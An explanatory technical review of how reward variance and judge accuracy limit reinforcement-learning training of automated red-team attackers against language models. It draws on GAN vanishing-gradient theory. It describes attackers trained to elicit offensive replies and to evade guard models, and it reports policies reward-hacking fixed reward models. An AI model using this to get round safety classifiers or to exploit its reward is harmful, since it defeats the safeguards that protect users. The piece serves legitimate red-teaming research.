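The gradient is the collection of slopes for all the parameters. L is the number of tokens in the output, and γ measures how strongly the token scores can respond to a small change in the parameters. As STD approaches zero, the right-hand side does too, so the gradient must also approach zero.

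The proof splits the texts into two sets at some distance c from the average reward.

1. Texts within c of the average have nearly equal rewards, so moving probability among them changes little. They contribute at most 2Lγc to the gradient.
2. Texts further away could matter more, but they must be rare. By Chebyshev's inequality, their total probability is at most STD²/c², and they contribute at most 4Lγ × STD²/c².
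3. A larger c raises the first limit and lowers the second. Setting c to STD^(2/3) makes both proportional to STD^(2/3), and they add up to the 6 in the theorem.

The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so an attacker whose attempts all score close to 0.5 is as stuck as one whose attempts all score close to 0.02. It also doesn't depend on whether the scores are right, so an attacker can learn slowly even from an accurate judge if the judge gives similar scores to everything the attacker is likely to write.

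The bound is only an upper limit, so a wide spread of rewards doesn't guarantee fast learning. It is also loose for yes-or-no rewards. When the success rate falls from 50% to one in ten thousand, the bound falls by a factor of about 14, while s(1 − s) falls by a factor of 2,500. The theorem's advantage is that it covers any bounded reward and any model that uses a softmax. Razin and colleagues also extend it to PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies.

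### How much this matters in practice

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. For each input, they estimated the spread of rewards from ten outputs of the untrained model, GPT-2 or T5-base. Three datasets contained many inputs with almost no spread and a low average reward: NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a text; ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table; and CommonGen. On these inputs, the untrained model often just continued the text it had been given, and every continuation scored about equally badly.

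The results are average rewards on the training data, compared with those from supervised learning on correct answers. Low spread in rewards was rarely a problem on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews.

| Dataset | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
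| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Reinforcement learning produced no improvement on NarrativeQA. In that dataset, inputs with more spread at the start also changed more during reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.48). Under supervised learning, the correlation was only 0.05.

These correlations could also arise if the slope was large enough but ten or so samples were too few to detect it. Razin and colleagues tested this with small classification tasks, where they could check the reward of every possible answer and compute the slope exactly. They first taught a model several labels for each example and then rewarded only one. For a tenth of the examples, the rewarded label was one the model had not learned to give. Even with the exact slope, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning did so quickly. The result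 held for three models, on images and text. Low variance can therefore stall training even when there is no sampling error.

They also prove, for a simple linear model, how long the two methods take to start classifying an example correctly. That time grows at least as fast as 1/STD² for reinforcement learning, but no faster than the logarithm of 1/STD for supervised learning. For example, a model might choose between two texts, only one of which succeeds. If training follows the exact slope of the success rate in small steps, reaching a 50% success rate takes about 93 times as long from a start of 0.01% as from a start of 1%. If the model instead imitates the successful text, the lower start takes less than twice as long.

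Three common remedies did not work on NarrativeQA. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher all gave lower rewards than the default. A higher learning rate multiplies every input's contribution by the same factor, so inputs with low variance still contribute little compared with the rest. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, did not help, and neither did an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for staying random. Both can create a non-zero slope, but there are so many possible texts that more randomness seldom leads to a good one.

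A warm start on correct answers worked far better and raised the reward on NarrativeQA to 0.537. On some datasets, a shorter warm start with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual imitation steps let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after the full warm start. The short warm start also greatly reduced the number of inputs with almost no spread in reward, which fits the idea that the model mainly needed to start producing outputs of unequal quality.

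These experiments used models that are small by today's standards, and none of the rewards came from a model trained on human preferences. The remedy is also difficult to apply to an attacker, because imitation requires examples of attacks that already work. A developer facing a cold start may not have even 1% of the examples that a normal warm start would use.

### A weak and a strong start in red teaming

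*No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) seems to show the effect directly. It repeated the red-teaming work of Perez and colleagues with small public models. The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with about 770 million parameters, the main target was the chatbot BlenderBot, and a public classifier judged whether its replies were offensive.

Before reinforcement learning, one attacker learned to imitate successful questions from the zero-shot method, which drew offensive replies only 1.67% of the time. A second attacker learned to imitate successful questions from the few-shot method, which drew offensive replies 14.7% of the time. The table gives the share of offensive replies before and after reinforcement learning for BlenderBot and two other chatbots.

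| Target | Weak start | Strong start |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 3.71% → 4.15% | 42.05% → 68.91% |
| Bart Base | 2.29% → 4.94% | 48.4% → 74.49% |
| Twitter model | 2.93% → 5.53% | 34.59% → 44.90% |

On BlenderBot, the strong start gained 27 percentage points and the weak start less than half a point. The weak start's gain could be chance unless each attacker asked about 15,000 questions. The variance formula predicts that the strong start should gain more, since s(1 − s) is about seven times larger at 42% than at 3.7%, and early gains make later ones easier. The results on the other two targets are less clear-cut, because the weak start still gained far fewer points but roughly doubled its success rate, a larger relative improvement than the strong start made.

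At a success rate of 3.7%, any sizeable batch should contain a few successes, and the reward was graded by the classifier's probability, so this was not a cold start either. If low variance held the weak attacker back, it did so by making the slope small and noisy rather than by removing the signal.

The comparison can't show that variance was the cause, because the two attackers differed in more than their success rates. They had imitated different questions, and the few-shot questions leaned heavily towards sexual content. After reinforcement learning, 83% of the strong attacker's questions contained the same sexual word. That attacker may have done well because it started with a theme that worked and only had to learn to repeat it. As in the original experiment, the classifier used in training also measured the results, so some of the gain could come from its reaction to that word.

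Perez and colleagues' results showed that the strength of the KL penalty can matter as much as the starting point. A penalty that suited the strong attacker might have held the weak one back. Isolating the effect of reward variance would require training copies of one attacker against targets of differing robustness, tuning the penalty for each, and recording the variance throughout training.

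## Can a classifier be too accurate to learn from?

A very accurate classifier can leave an attacker with nothing to learn, but accuracy is rarely the only reason. When the attacker is trying to fool the classifier, each error the developer fixes removes a way to win. When the classifier instead judges attacks on another model, a real success still gets a higher reward than a failure, however accurate the classifier is. The signal then disappears only when the target model stops failing or when the scores of different attempts are too similar. The answer also depends on how accuracy is defined.

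### Three meanings of accuracy

A classifier might rank texts correctly from least to most harmful. It might give scores close to 0 or 1. Or it might put every text that a particular attacker produces on the correct side of the threshold.

These properties don't always occur together. In the exercise example, suppose the attacker's passages lead to four kinds of summary, and only the last counts as a success. The table gives invented scores from four classifiers that all use a threshold of 0.5. The bottom row gives the variance of each classifier's scores if the four kinds of summary are equally likely.

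| Summary | Right order only | Extreme scores only | No errors only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention exercise | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Mentions a park | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Mentions that many people enjoy walking | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Urges a daily walk | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.0005 | 0.235 | 0.022 | 0.173 |

None of the three properties removes the signal by itself. The classifier in the last column has all of them, and an attacker could easily learn from it because the successful summary scores far above the rest. The classifier that only gets the order right gives little signal because its scores are all within 0.06 of each other. The one that only gives extreme scores has the largest variance, but it would train the attacker to produce summaries that don't mention exercise.

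If the attacker never produces the fourth summary, the scores in the last column are only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, with a variance of about 0.00007. The classifier is as good as before, but the texts it scores no longer differ much. The "no errors only" classifier's scores still have 100 times as much variance on the same three summaries, but they fall as the summaries get closer to the goal, so they would push the attacker the wrong way.

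### Why the opponent and the judge differ

Suppose Deng and colleagues' guardrail labels four rewritten texts correctly, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. Under their logarithmic reward, the attacker receives 0.05, 0.11, 0.36 and 0.51, so it can still learn which texts came closest to fooling the guardrail. If the probabilities were all between 0.998 and 0.999, the rewards would all be 0.001 or 0.002, and the attacker could barely tell the attempts apart. The signal from this reward vanishes when the guardrail is both right and confident, whereas a reward given only for actual misjudgements provides no signal whenever the guardrail is right, even if it is unsure.

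When a guardrail correctly classifies every text an attacker writes, the attacker stalls because there are no errors for it to find. A different attacker might still write texts that the same guardrail misclassifies.

The learning signal can run out because the target has become robust. Every attempt then gets a low score, even from a perfect classifier, so neither the classifier nor its accuracy is the cause.

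A judge can also lose the signal by giving nearly the same score to all failed attacks, however close they came to succeeding. Suppose one reply is a flat refusal and another nearly does what the attacker wanted. A judge that scores them 0.001 and 0.003 ranks them correctly, as does one that scores them 0.02 and 0.35, but the second gives an attacker with no successes a much larger difference to learn from.

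### How a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

The main theoretical work on this question comes from ordinary alignment training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model trains on scores from a reward model, which estimates how much people would like each answer. The reward model has the same job as an attacker's judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why more accurate reward models don't always produce better language models.

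Accuracy here is the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward, the quantity developers want to increase, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Reward variance depends on the distances between scores, since it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers.

Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over all the tasks. Their first theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a chosen amount:

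time ≥ C / V^(1/3)

If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. C depends on the size of the desired gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the length of the texts and how much the model's outputs change when its parameters change. The theorem applies to the true reward as well as to the score used in training. When a reward model's scores barely differ, training hardly changes the parameters, so the language model can't improve quickly by any measure.

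The 2023 gradient bound doesn't prove this on its own, because it limits the slope only at one moment, and a small slope could still grow rapidly during training. Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the slope can't grow quickly.

Their second theorem compares two reward models for the same language model.

1. One has perfect accuracy, but all its scores lie between 0 and 1/T, where T can be as large as one likes. Its variance is at most 1/T², and the time needed for a given gain in true reward grows at least in proportion to T.
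2. The other gives a score of 1 to a single good answer and scores near 0 to all the rest, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, because it is right only about pairs that include the good answer. The time needed is at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the good answer.

The inaccurate reward model works because it scores the one good answer correctly and clearly above the others. Learning is still slow from a cold start, since 1/p is enormous when the good answer is very unlikely. A more general version of the theorem shows that almost any level of accuracy is compatible with both fast and slow learning, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models usually make learning slow.

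A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained. Suppose there are two good answers, and two reward models that each give 1 to a different one of them and −1 to everything else. A language model that already writes the first answer fairly often learns quickly from the reward model that gives that answer 1. It learns very slowly from the other reward model, because nearly everything it writes scores −1. The result is reversed for a language model that writes the second answer more often.

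Instead of training against a reward model, a developer could generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, because only the order of the scores matters. The same should hold for a red team that uses a judge only to pick the best of many attacks.

The second and third theorems assume a tabular policy, in which every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. Learning to write one answer then doesn't change the relative odds of the others, whereas a real language model also becomes more likely to write similar answers. The first theorem covers ordinary language models, but all three assume that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Real training only estimates the gradient from samples.

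### What the experiments found

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Human ratings are expensive, so they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had ranked. The first model's pairs all came from Pythia itself, and each later model's training set took a larger share from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers written by other models.

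They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. They then put all the reward models on a common scale, because otherwise multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without separating the answers any better.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
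|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The language model trained on the squeezed scores improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate reward models. After one pass of training, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and overall accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains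 from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell. Language models trained on accurate reward models also usually drifted less from the starting model in reaching a given true reward.

These results are weaker evidence against accuracy than they first appear. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the model's own answers rise together, so either could explain the differences in learning. The negative correlation for accuracy depends heavily on the squeezed model, which was designed to give almost no signal on half the prompts. The correlation between variance and true gain also fell in three further experiments, to 0.41 with a smaller Pythia model, 0.26 when that model had different initial training, and 0.39 with another stand-in for the true reward. Each correlation is based on only about half a dozen reward models.

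The training method may matter too. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which resembles GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all the scores in a group shrink by the same factor, GRPO's division cancels the shrinkage, so a GRPO attacker might still learn at close to the normal speed. This would stop working once the differences between scores became smaller than the noise, or smaller than the cut-off that Liu and colleagues use to discard groups. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also amplifies noise, and when Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary tests, their results didn't change.

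They then tested the third theorem with four public reward models and several language models. The table shows the average gain in true reward for the three smallest.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

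A different reward model performed best in each column, although some of the gaps are small. Repeating the Llama-3.2-1B runs with GRPO produced four gains between 0.274 and 0.290, too close to tell which reward model was best.

### Variance that teaches the wrong thing

The reward model RM-Gemma-2B shows why a developer shouldn't choose a judge by variance alone. The scores it gave had the highest variance for all three language models, and they also rose the most in training. With Llama-3.2-1B, they rose by 0.898, while the next largest rise was 0.743. But it ranked the language models' own answers less accurately than the other reward models, and training with it produced the smallest gain in true reward for two of the three language models.

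A judge with yes-or-no verdicts can also produce variance just by making mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the measured success rate shows how much of it is useful. If s is the true success rate and the judge's error rates stay constant, the slope of the measured rate is

(TPR − FPR) × ds/dθ

A constant false-positive rate (FPR) gives every failed attempt the same expected bonus. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on such errors, explains that the group baseline removes that bonus. The extra reward that a real success earns on average remains, and it equals the true-positive rate (TPR) minus the FPR.

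Suppose that 1% of attacks really succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. It will mark about 31% of attacks as successes. The variance of its verdicts is 0.21, roughly 21 times that of a perfect judge, but the useful slope (TPR minus FPR) is only 60% as large. If training divides by the standard deviation of a large group, the useful part of the update is about one-eighth as large as with a perfect judge, so the attacker learns more slowly despite the higher variance.

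Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for a whole training run. If the true positive rate (TPR) exceeds the false positive rate (FPR), errors slow learning but don't change the final result. If the two are equal, the model drifts without improving, and if FPR is higher, it learns to produce wrong answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the verdicts, and its accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicts.

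Moderate error may do little harm in practice. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks with false-positive and false-negative rates from 5% to 50%. The best average score on the unit tests was 0.892 when both rates were 5% and 0.869 when both were 30%. The best score was still 0.781 when both were 50%, where the verdicts carried no information, so most of that performance must have come from something else, such as the model's starting ability. Error does more harm to an attacker that rarely succeeds, because even a small false-positive rate can produce more false wins than real ones.

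These calculations assume that the judge's errors fall at random among failures and among successes. But a fixed judge probably repeats its mistakes on the same kind of text. The attacker can learn to produce that kind of text, which raises the false-positive rate during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tracked two fixed reward models on a summarisation task. They performed about equally well at first, but the one with 1 billion parameters lost accuracy much faster than the one with 2.8 billion. A judge that makes no errors on the untrained attacker's texts may therefore make many after the attacker has trained.

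The randomness of the target's replies also adds useless variance to an attacker's reward. Suppose every attack has the same 10% chance of success. More than half the groups of eight attacks will contain both successes and failures and so look informative, but the attacker can learn nothing from them because no attack is better than any other.

*p1* (2026) measured this effect in a similar setting, where one model learns to write instructions for another. It split the variance into differences between instructions and random differences between replies to the same instruction. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the differences between instructions were larger, and the model could easily find better ones. On AIME mathematics contest problems, the random differences were larger, and training on the whole 2024 set brought no improvement. Training on a single problem could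 succeed if the instructions affected the answers enough.

### Later tests of the theory

Two papers build on the link between reward variance and learning. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the expected improvement on a task is at least proportional to the task's reward variance. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards to raise their variance. Neither approach can make an unreliable score reliable, so a higher score may not reflect a real improvement.

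*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that high reward variance at the start of training doesn't guarantee fast learning. In one example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at first, training on the true rewards makes the model write it almost every time. The rewards then hardly differ, and learning stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the model learns to write the best answer directly. The wrong rewards have less variance at the start, but they keep the model from getting stuck on the mediocre answer.

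For an attacker, the mediocre answer could be a near-miss. If the attacker never succeeds, differences between near-misses may be its only learning signal, and a judge that gives them all nearly the same score removes it. If the attacker sometimes succeeds, generous scores for near-misses could keep it producing them rather than improving. The effect of these scores depends largely on how closely near-misses resemble successes. Shang and colleagues prove that credit for a mediocre answer does less harm when it is similar to a good one, and may even be necessary when the two are extremely similar.

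The trap appeared in an experiment that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. With some other pairs of constraints, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 reward models each to see whether a better measure of accuracy could predict the results. Their measure doesn't count a ranking mistake if the worse answers all score below the language model's average, since training would discourage those answers anyway. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It is therefore risky to choose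 a judge by any single number measured before training.

### Does this apply to attackers?

The first theorem of Razin and colleagues should carry over to attackers with a fixed target and a fixed classifier, because it doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. The relevant variance is that of R(x), the average reward for each attack, so random differences between the target's replies to the same attack don't contribute to it. Applying the rest of their findings to attackers is inference, since none of their experiments involved an attacker or a harm classifier. Attackers also often start with far fewer successes than ordinary language models do in alignment training.

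The theorems also concern the accuracy of the reward, which can differ from the accuracy of the classifier. The two are the same when the classifier serves as a judge, but when it is the attacker's opponent, the reward is accurate if it correctly identifies the classifier's mistakes, which depends on the label of the original text. A guardrail could therefore become less accurate while the reward for fooling it stayed perfectly accurate.

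Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) provide more direct evidence on judges in *There are Levels to It*. They trained attackers to converse with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each rewarded by a different guard model. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded on HarmBench within five turns.

| Guard model used in training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3, 8 billion parameters | 75.2% |
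| LlamaGuard 3, 1 billion parameters | 75.1% |
| LlamaGuard 2, 8 billion parameters | 69.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 62.2% |

Belaire and colleagues conclude that stronger guard models produce better attackers, the opposite of what one would expect if accuracy itself made a judge hard to learn from. But the reward was the guard model's "unsafe" probability for the target's reply minus its "unsafe" probability for the attacker's own message, so the attacker was also being trained to evade the guard model. Four guard models are also too few to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of how widely each model's scores are spread.

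## Is this the vanishing-gradient problem of generative adversarial networks?

Only part of the vanishing-gradient problem of generative adversarial networks (GANs) applies to red-team attackers. A GAN trains one neural network, the generator, to produce realistic images by having it fool another, the critic. Researchers found, before automated red teaming existed, that when the critic got too good at spotting fakes, the generator's gradient shrank almost to nothing. An attacker whose attempts all score near zero seems to be in the same position, and one piece of the GAN problem, a reward formula that goes flat for the losing side, carries over almost exactly. Most of the rest doesn't, because a GAN's generator learns from its critic in a different way and the critic keeps changing.

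### How a GAN trains

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A generator turns random numbers into an image, such as a handwritten digit. A discriminator looks at an image and gives the probability D that it came from the training data and not from the generator. The paper compares the two to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between them:

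1. The discriminator's parameters change so that D rises on real images and falls on generated ones.
2. The discriminator then stays still while the generator's parameters change so that D rises on the generated images.

In the second step, the training program works backwards from D, through the discriminator, to the pixels of the image, and then to the generator's parameters. It computes how D would change if each pixel were slightly brighter and adjusts the generator accordingly. The policy gradient never uses this kind of information.

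For any given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = p_data / (p_data + p_gen)

where p_data and p_gen are the probability densities of the image under the real data and under the generator. If the real data are three times as likely as the generator to produce an image, D is 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, with unlimited capacity, the game has one solution. The generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and D is 0.5 for every image.

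### Why the first loss goes flat

In the original formulation, the generator is trained to minimise log(1 − D). The discriminator computes a raw score a, which can be any number, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with D = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)). The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D, so it vanishes as D approaches 0.

Early in training, the generator's images are obviously fake, so D might be 0.0001. The slope then has a size of only 0.0001, so the training signal is weakest when the generator's images are worst. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest minimising −log D. Its slope with respect to a is −(1 − D), which has a size of 0.9999 when D is 0.0001. Researchers call the first loss saturating and the second non-saturating.

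Both losses have the same solution in theory, so the change affects only how the generator reaches it. According to *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), the 2014 paper's published experiments already used the second loss. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this loss as a heuristic whose only purpose is to give each player a strong gradient when that player is losing.

However, the new loss fixes only one factor in the generator's gradient, which multiplies the slope of the loss by the slope of the raw score with respect to the image. If small changes in the image barely change the raw score, the second slope is tiny whichever loss the developer picks.

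### Why a perfect discriminator has no slope

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) asked why the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator improved, under either loss.

1. A generator can produce only a thin slice of all possible images. If it turns 100 random numbers into an image with thousands of pixel values, its images lie on a surface with at most 100 dimensions. Real images probably occupy a thin surface too.
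2. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a wide area. Two curves drawn on paper normally cross only at isolated points, and if they did run together for a stretch, a tiny random nudge would separate them. So practically no generated image is also a possible real one.
3. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, with D = 1 on real images and D = 0 on generated ones. In the simplest case, the two sets of images are some distance δ apart. D can then stay at exactly 1 within δ/3 of the real images and at exactly 0 within δ/3 of the generated ones. It is constant around every image, so its slope there is zero.
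4. An actual discriminator only comes close to this. Let ε be a limit on how far it is from the perfect one, counting errors in both its outputs and its slopes, and let M limit how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's parameters. The slope of log(1 − D) has the size of D's slope divided by 1 − D. On generated images, D's slope is smaller than ε and 1 − D is larger than 1 − ε, which gives

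size of the generator's gradient < M × ε / (1 − ε)

If ε is 0.01, the gradient is below about 0.0101 × M. As ε approaches zero, so does the gradient.

The argument holds even when the generated images look excellent, because the two surfaces can lie extremely close together without overlapping. But the bound forces the gradient towards zero only if the discriminator is extremely confident as well as accurate, and its output is almost flat around the generated images. For example, a discriminator that gives every real image 0.6 and every generated image 0.4 makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. But it is at least 0.4 away from the perfect discriminator, so the bound on the gradient is at least 0.67 × M.

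To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator each time and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error went to zero even against the generator trained for 25 passes, which produced remarkably good images. In some runs, the discriminator's accuracy reached 1 in fewer than 50 iterations. The gradient for the saturating loss also fell quickly, by as much as five orders of magnitude after 4,000 iterations.

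Freezing the generator gave the discriminator far more training than it would normally get. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, updated the discriminator only once for each generator update. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a discriminator gets far ahead of the generator, but not how often that occurs.

### The second loss and softer distances

The non-saturating loss instead produces unstable gradients. Its gradient contains the slope of the discriminator's output D divided by D. Close to a perfect discriminator, both are nearly zero, so their ratio depends on the discriminator's tiny errors. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if those errors were independent random noise, the updates would follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that averaging over more images doesn't steady the result.

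Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independent noise is too strong an assumption, so they repeated the frozen-generator experiment with the −log D loss. The gradients grew rapidly and became noisier, except when the GAN had already converged, and following them made the images noticeably worse. They also show that this loss heavily penalises unrealistic images but hardly penalises the generator for leaving out whole kinds of image, which may explain why GANs often produce less variety than their training data.

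Their first remedy is to add random noise to both the real and the generated images. The noise spreads out the two distributions until they overlap, so the best discriminator has a gradient that moves generated images towards nearby real ones. They also propose a different measure of success, the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other.

Suppose that all real samples sit at one point on a line and all generated samples sit at another point a distance d away. With a perfect discriminator, minimising the original GAN loss amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is log 2 whether d is 10 or 0.001 and drops to zero only when d is exactly zero. The Wasserstein distance is d, so it shrinks as the generated samples get closer to the real ones.

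Other researchers also softened the discriminator. *Probabilistic Generative Adversarial Networks* (Eghbal-zadeh and Widmer, 2017) replaced its real-or-fake output with a likelihood that falls gradually as an image becomes less like the real ones. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) kept the original log(1 − D) loss but limited how much information about each image the discriminator could use, so that it could not perfectly separate real images from generated ones.

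Peng and colleagues also applied their method to imitation learning, in which a simulated humanoid learns to run or do acrobatics from recordings of people. The discriminator's score replaces a hand-written reward, much as a classifier's score does for an attacker. They warn that a weak discriminator can also hold back learning, so weakening the discriminator is not a remedy in itself.

### Where the two problems differ

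| | GAN | Attacker with a fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Match the distribution of real data | Produce texts that earn a high reward |
| Critic during training | Keeps learning to reject the generator's latest samples | Stays the same |
| What the update uses | The critic's slope at each sample | Differences between the rewards of different samples |
| When the signal vanishes | The critic's output is flat around each sample | All the samples earn nearly the same reward |
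| When training has fully succeeded | The critic can't tell real from generated | Every attempt succeeds |

A confident critic can weaken the learning signal in both cases, because it gives every sample nearly the same score. If a discriminator's outputs on generated images all lie between 0 and ε, their standard deviation can't exceed ε/2. If those outputs serve as the reward, the bound of Razin and colleagues then makes the policy gradient small too. A critic that is nearly perfect in Arjovsky and Bottou's sense would therefore leave both a GAN generator and a policy-gradient attacker with little gradient to learn from.

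But each kind of learner can also get stuck where the other would not. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and four attempts receive 0, 0, 0 and 1. Small changes to a reply rarely change the verdict, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and a GAN generator would learn nothing. The policy gradient would still provide a signal, because the advantages are −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.75. Now suppose four attempts all score 0.3 with a judge whose output responds strongly to small changes. The slope would give a learner that can use it a direction for improvement, but the policy gradient would be zero because all four advantages are zero.

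The slope problem can affect red teaming directly if the attack uses the classifier's slope. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) developed a method called Gradient-Based Red Teaming, which works backwards through a frozen safety classifier and the target model to improve a prompt. If the classifier's output is flat around the target's reply, the method loses its direction just as a GAN generator does. (Most attackers don't work this way, partly because text consists of separate tokens that can't change by a small amount.)

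Arjovsky and Bottou's reason for expecting a perfect discriminator doesn't apply to a fixed harm classifier either. A discriminator becomes nearly perfect because it trains on the generator's latest samples. A harm classifier was trained before the attacker wrote anything, and it separates harmful texts from harmless ones, either of which the attacker may elicit. Because the classifier doesn't change, once the attacker finds a kind of text that scores well, later texts of that kind will keep scoring well. The rewards will then vary more, and learning should speed up.

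The drawback of a fixed classifier is that the attacker can exploit its mistakes for as long as training lasts. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in small language models trained to imitate GPT-5-Chat. A discriminator learned to tell the small model's answers from GPT-5-Chat's, and its score served as the reward for GRPO. When the discriminator was frozen, the small model began exploiting it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

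Chi and colleagues' system is a GAN that learns by policy gradient, so it also shows how such a learner is affected when the discriminator's task is easy. Normally the small model first learned to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers directly. Without that preparation, its rating on the main test fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the discriminator distinguishing the two models too easily at first. Leaving out the discriminator's own preparation lowered the rating more, to 49.0.

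Neither change stopped the model from learning. One likely reason is that the reward was the discriminator's raw score, without the squeezing step that flattens D near zero. A discriminator that always ranks GPT-5-Chat's answer first can still give the small model's answers different scores.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also pairs a discriminator with GRPO, but it keeps the discriminator's task from being too easy in a different way. The discriminator learns to distinguish human answers from model answers that have already passed a correctness check, so it can't succeed just by spotting obvious errors. The method also uses a replay buffer, because discriminators tend to forget and models tend to cycle between patterns. A fixed classifier can't forget, so it doesn't cause an attacker to cycle in this way.

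### The reward formula

The closest parallel is in the formula that turns the judge's score, r, into a reward. Perez and colleagues used −log(1 − r), and Srivastava and colleagues used three times that. Maximising −log(1 − r) is the same as minimising log(1 − r), which is the GAN generator's saturating loss with r in place of D. The attacker's counterpart to the non-saturating loss would be a reward of log r.

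The following numbers are a new calculation, not a result from either study.

| Judge's score r | −log(1 − r) | log r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | −4.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.01 |

Suppose two attacks fail, and the judge gives the first reply a probability r of 0.0001 of being offensive and the second 0.01. The rewards differ by only about 0.01 under −log(1 − r) but by about 4.6 under log r, so log r gives the second attack a much clearer advantage. Near success, −log(1 − r) separates scores better than log r, which hardly differs between 0.9 and 0.99.

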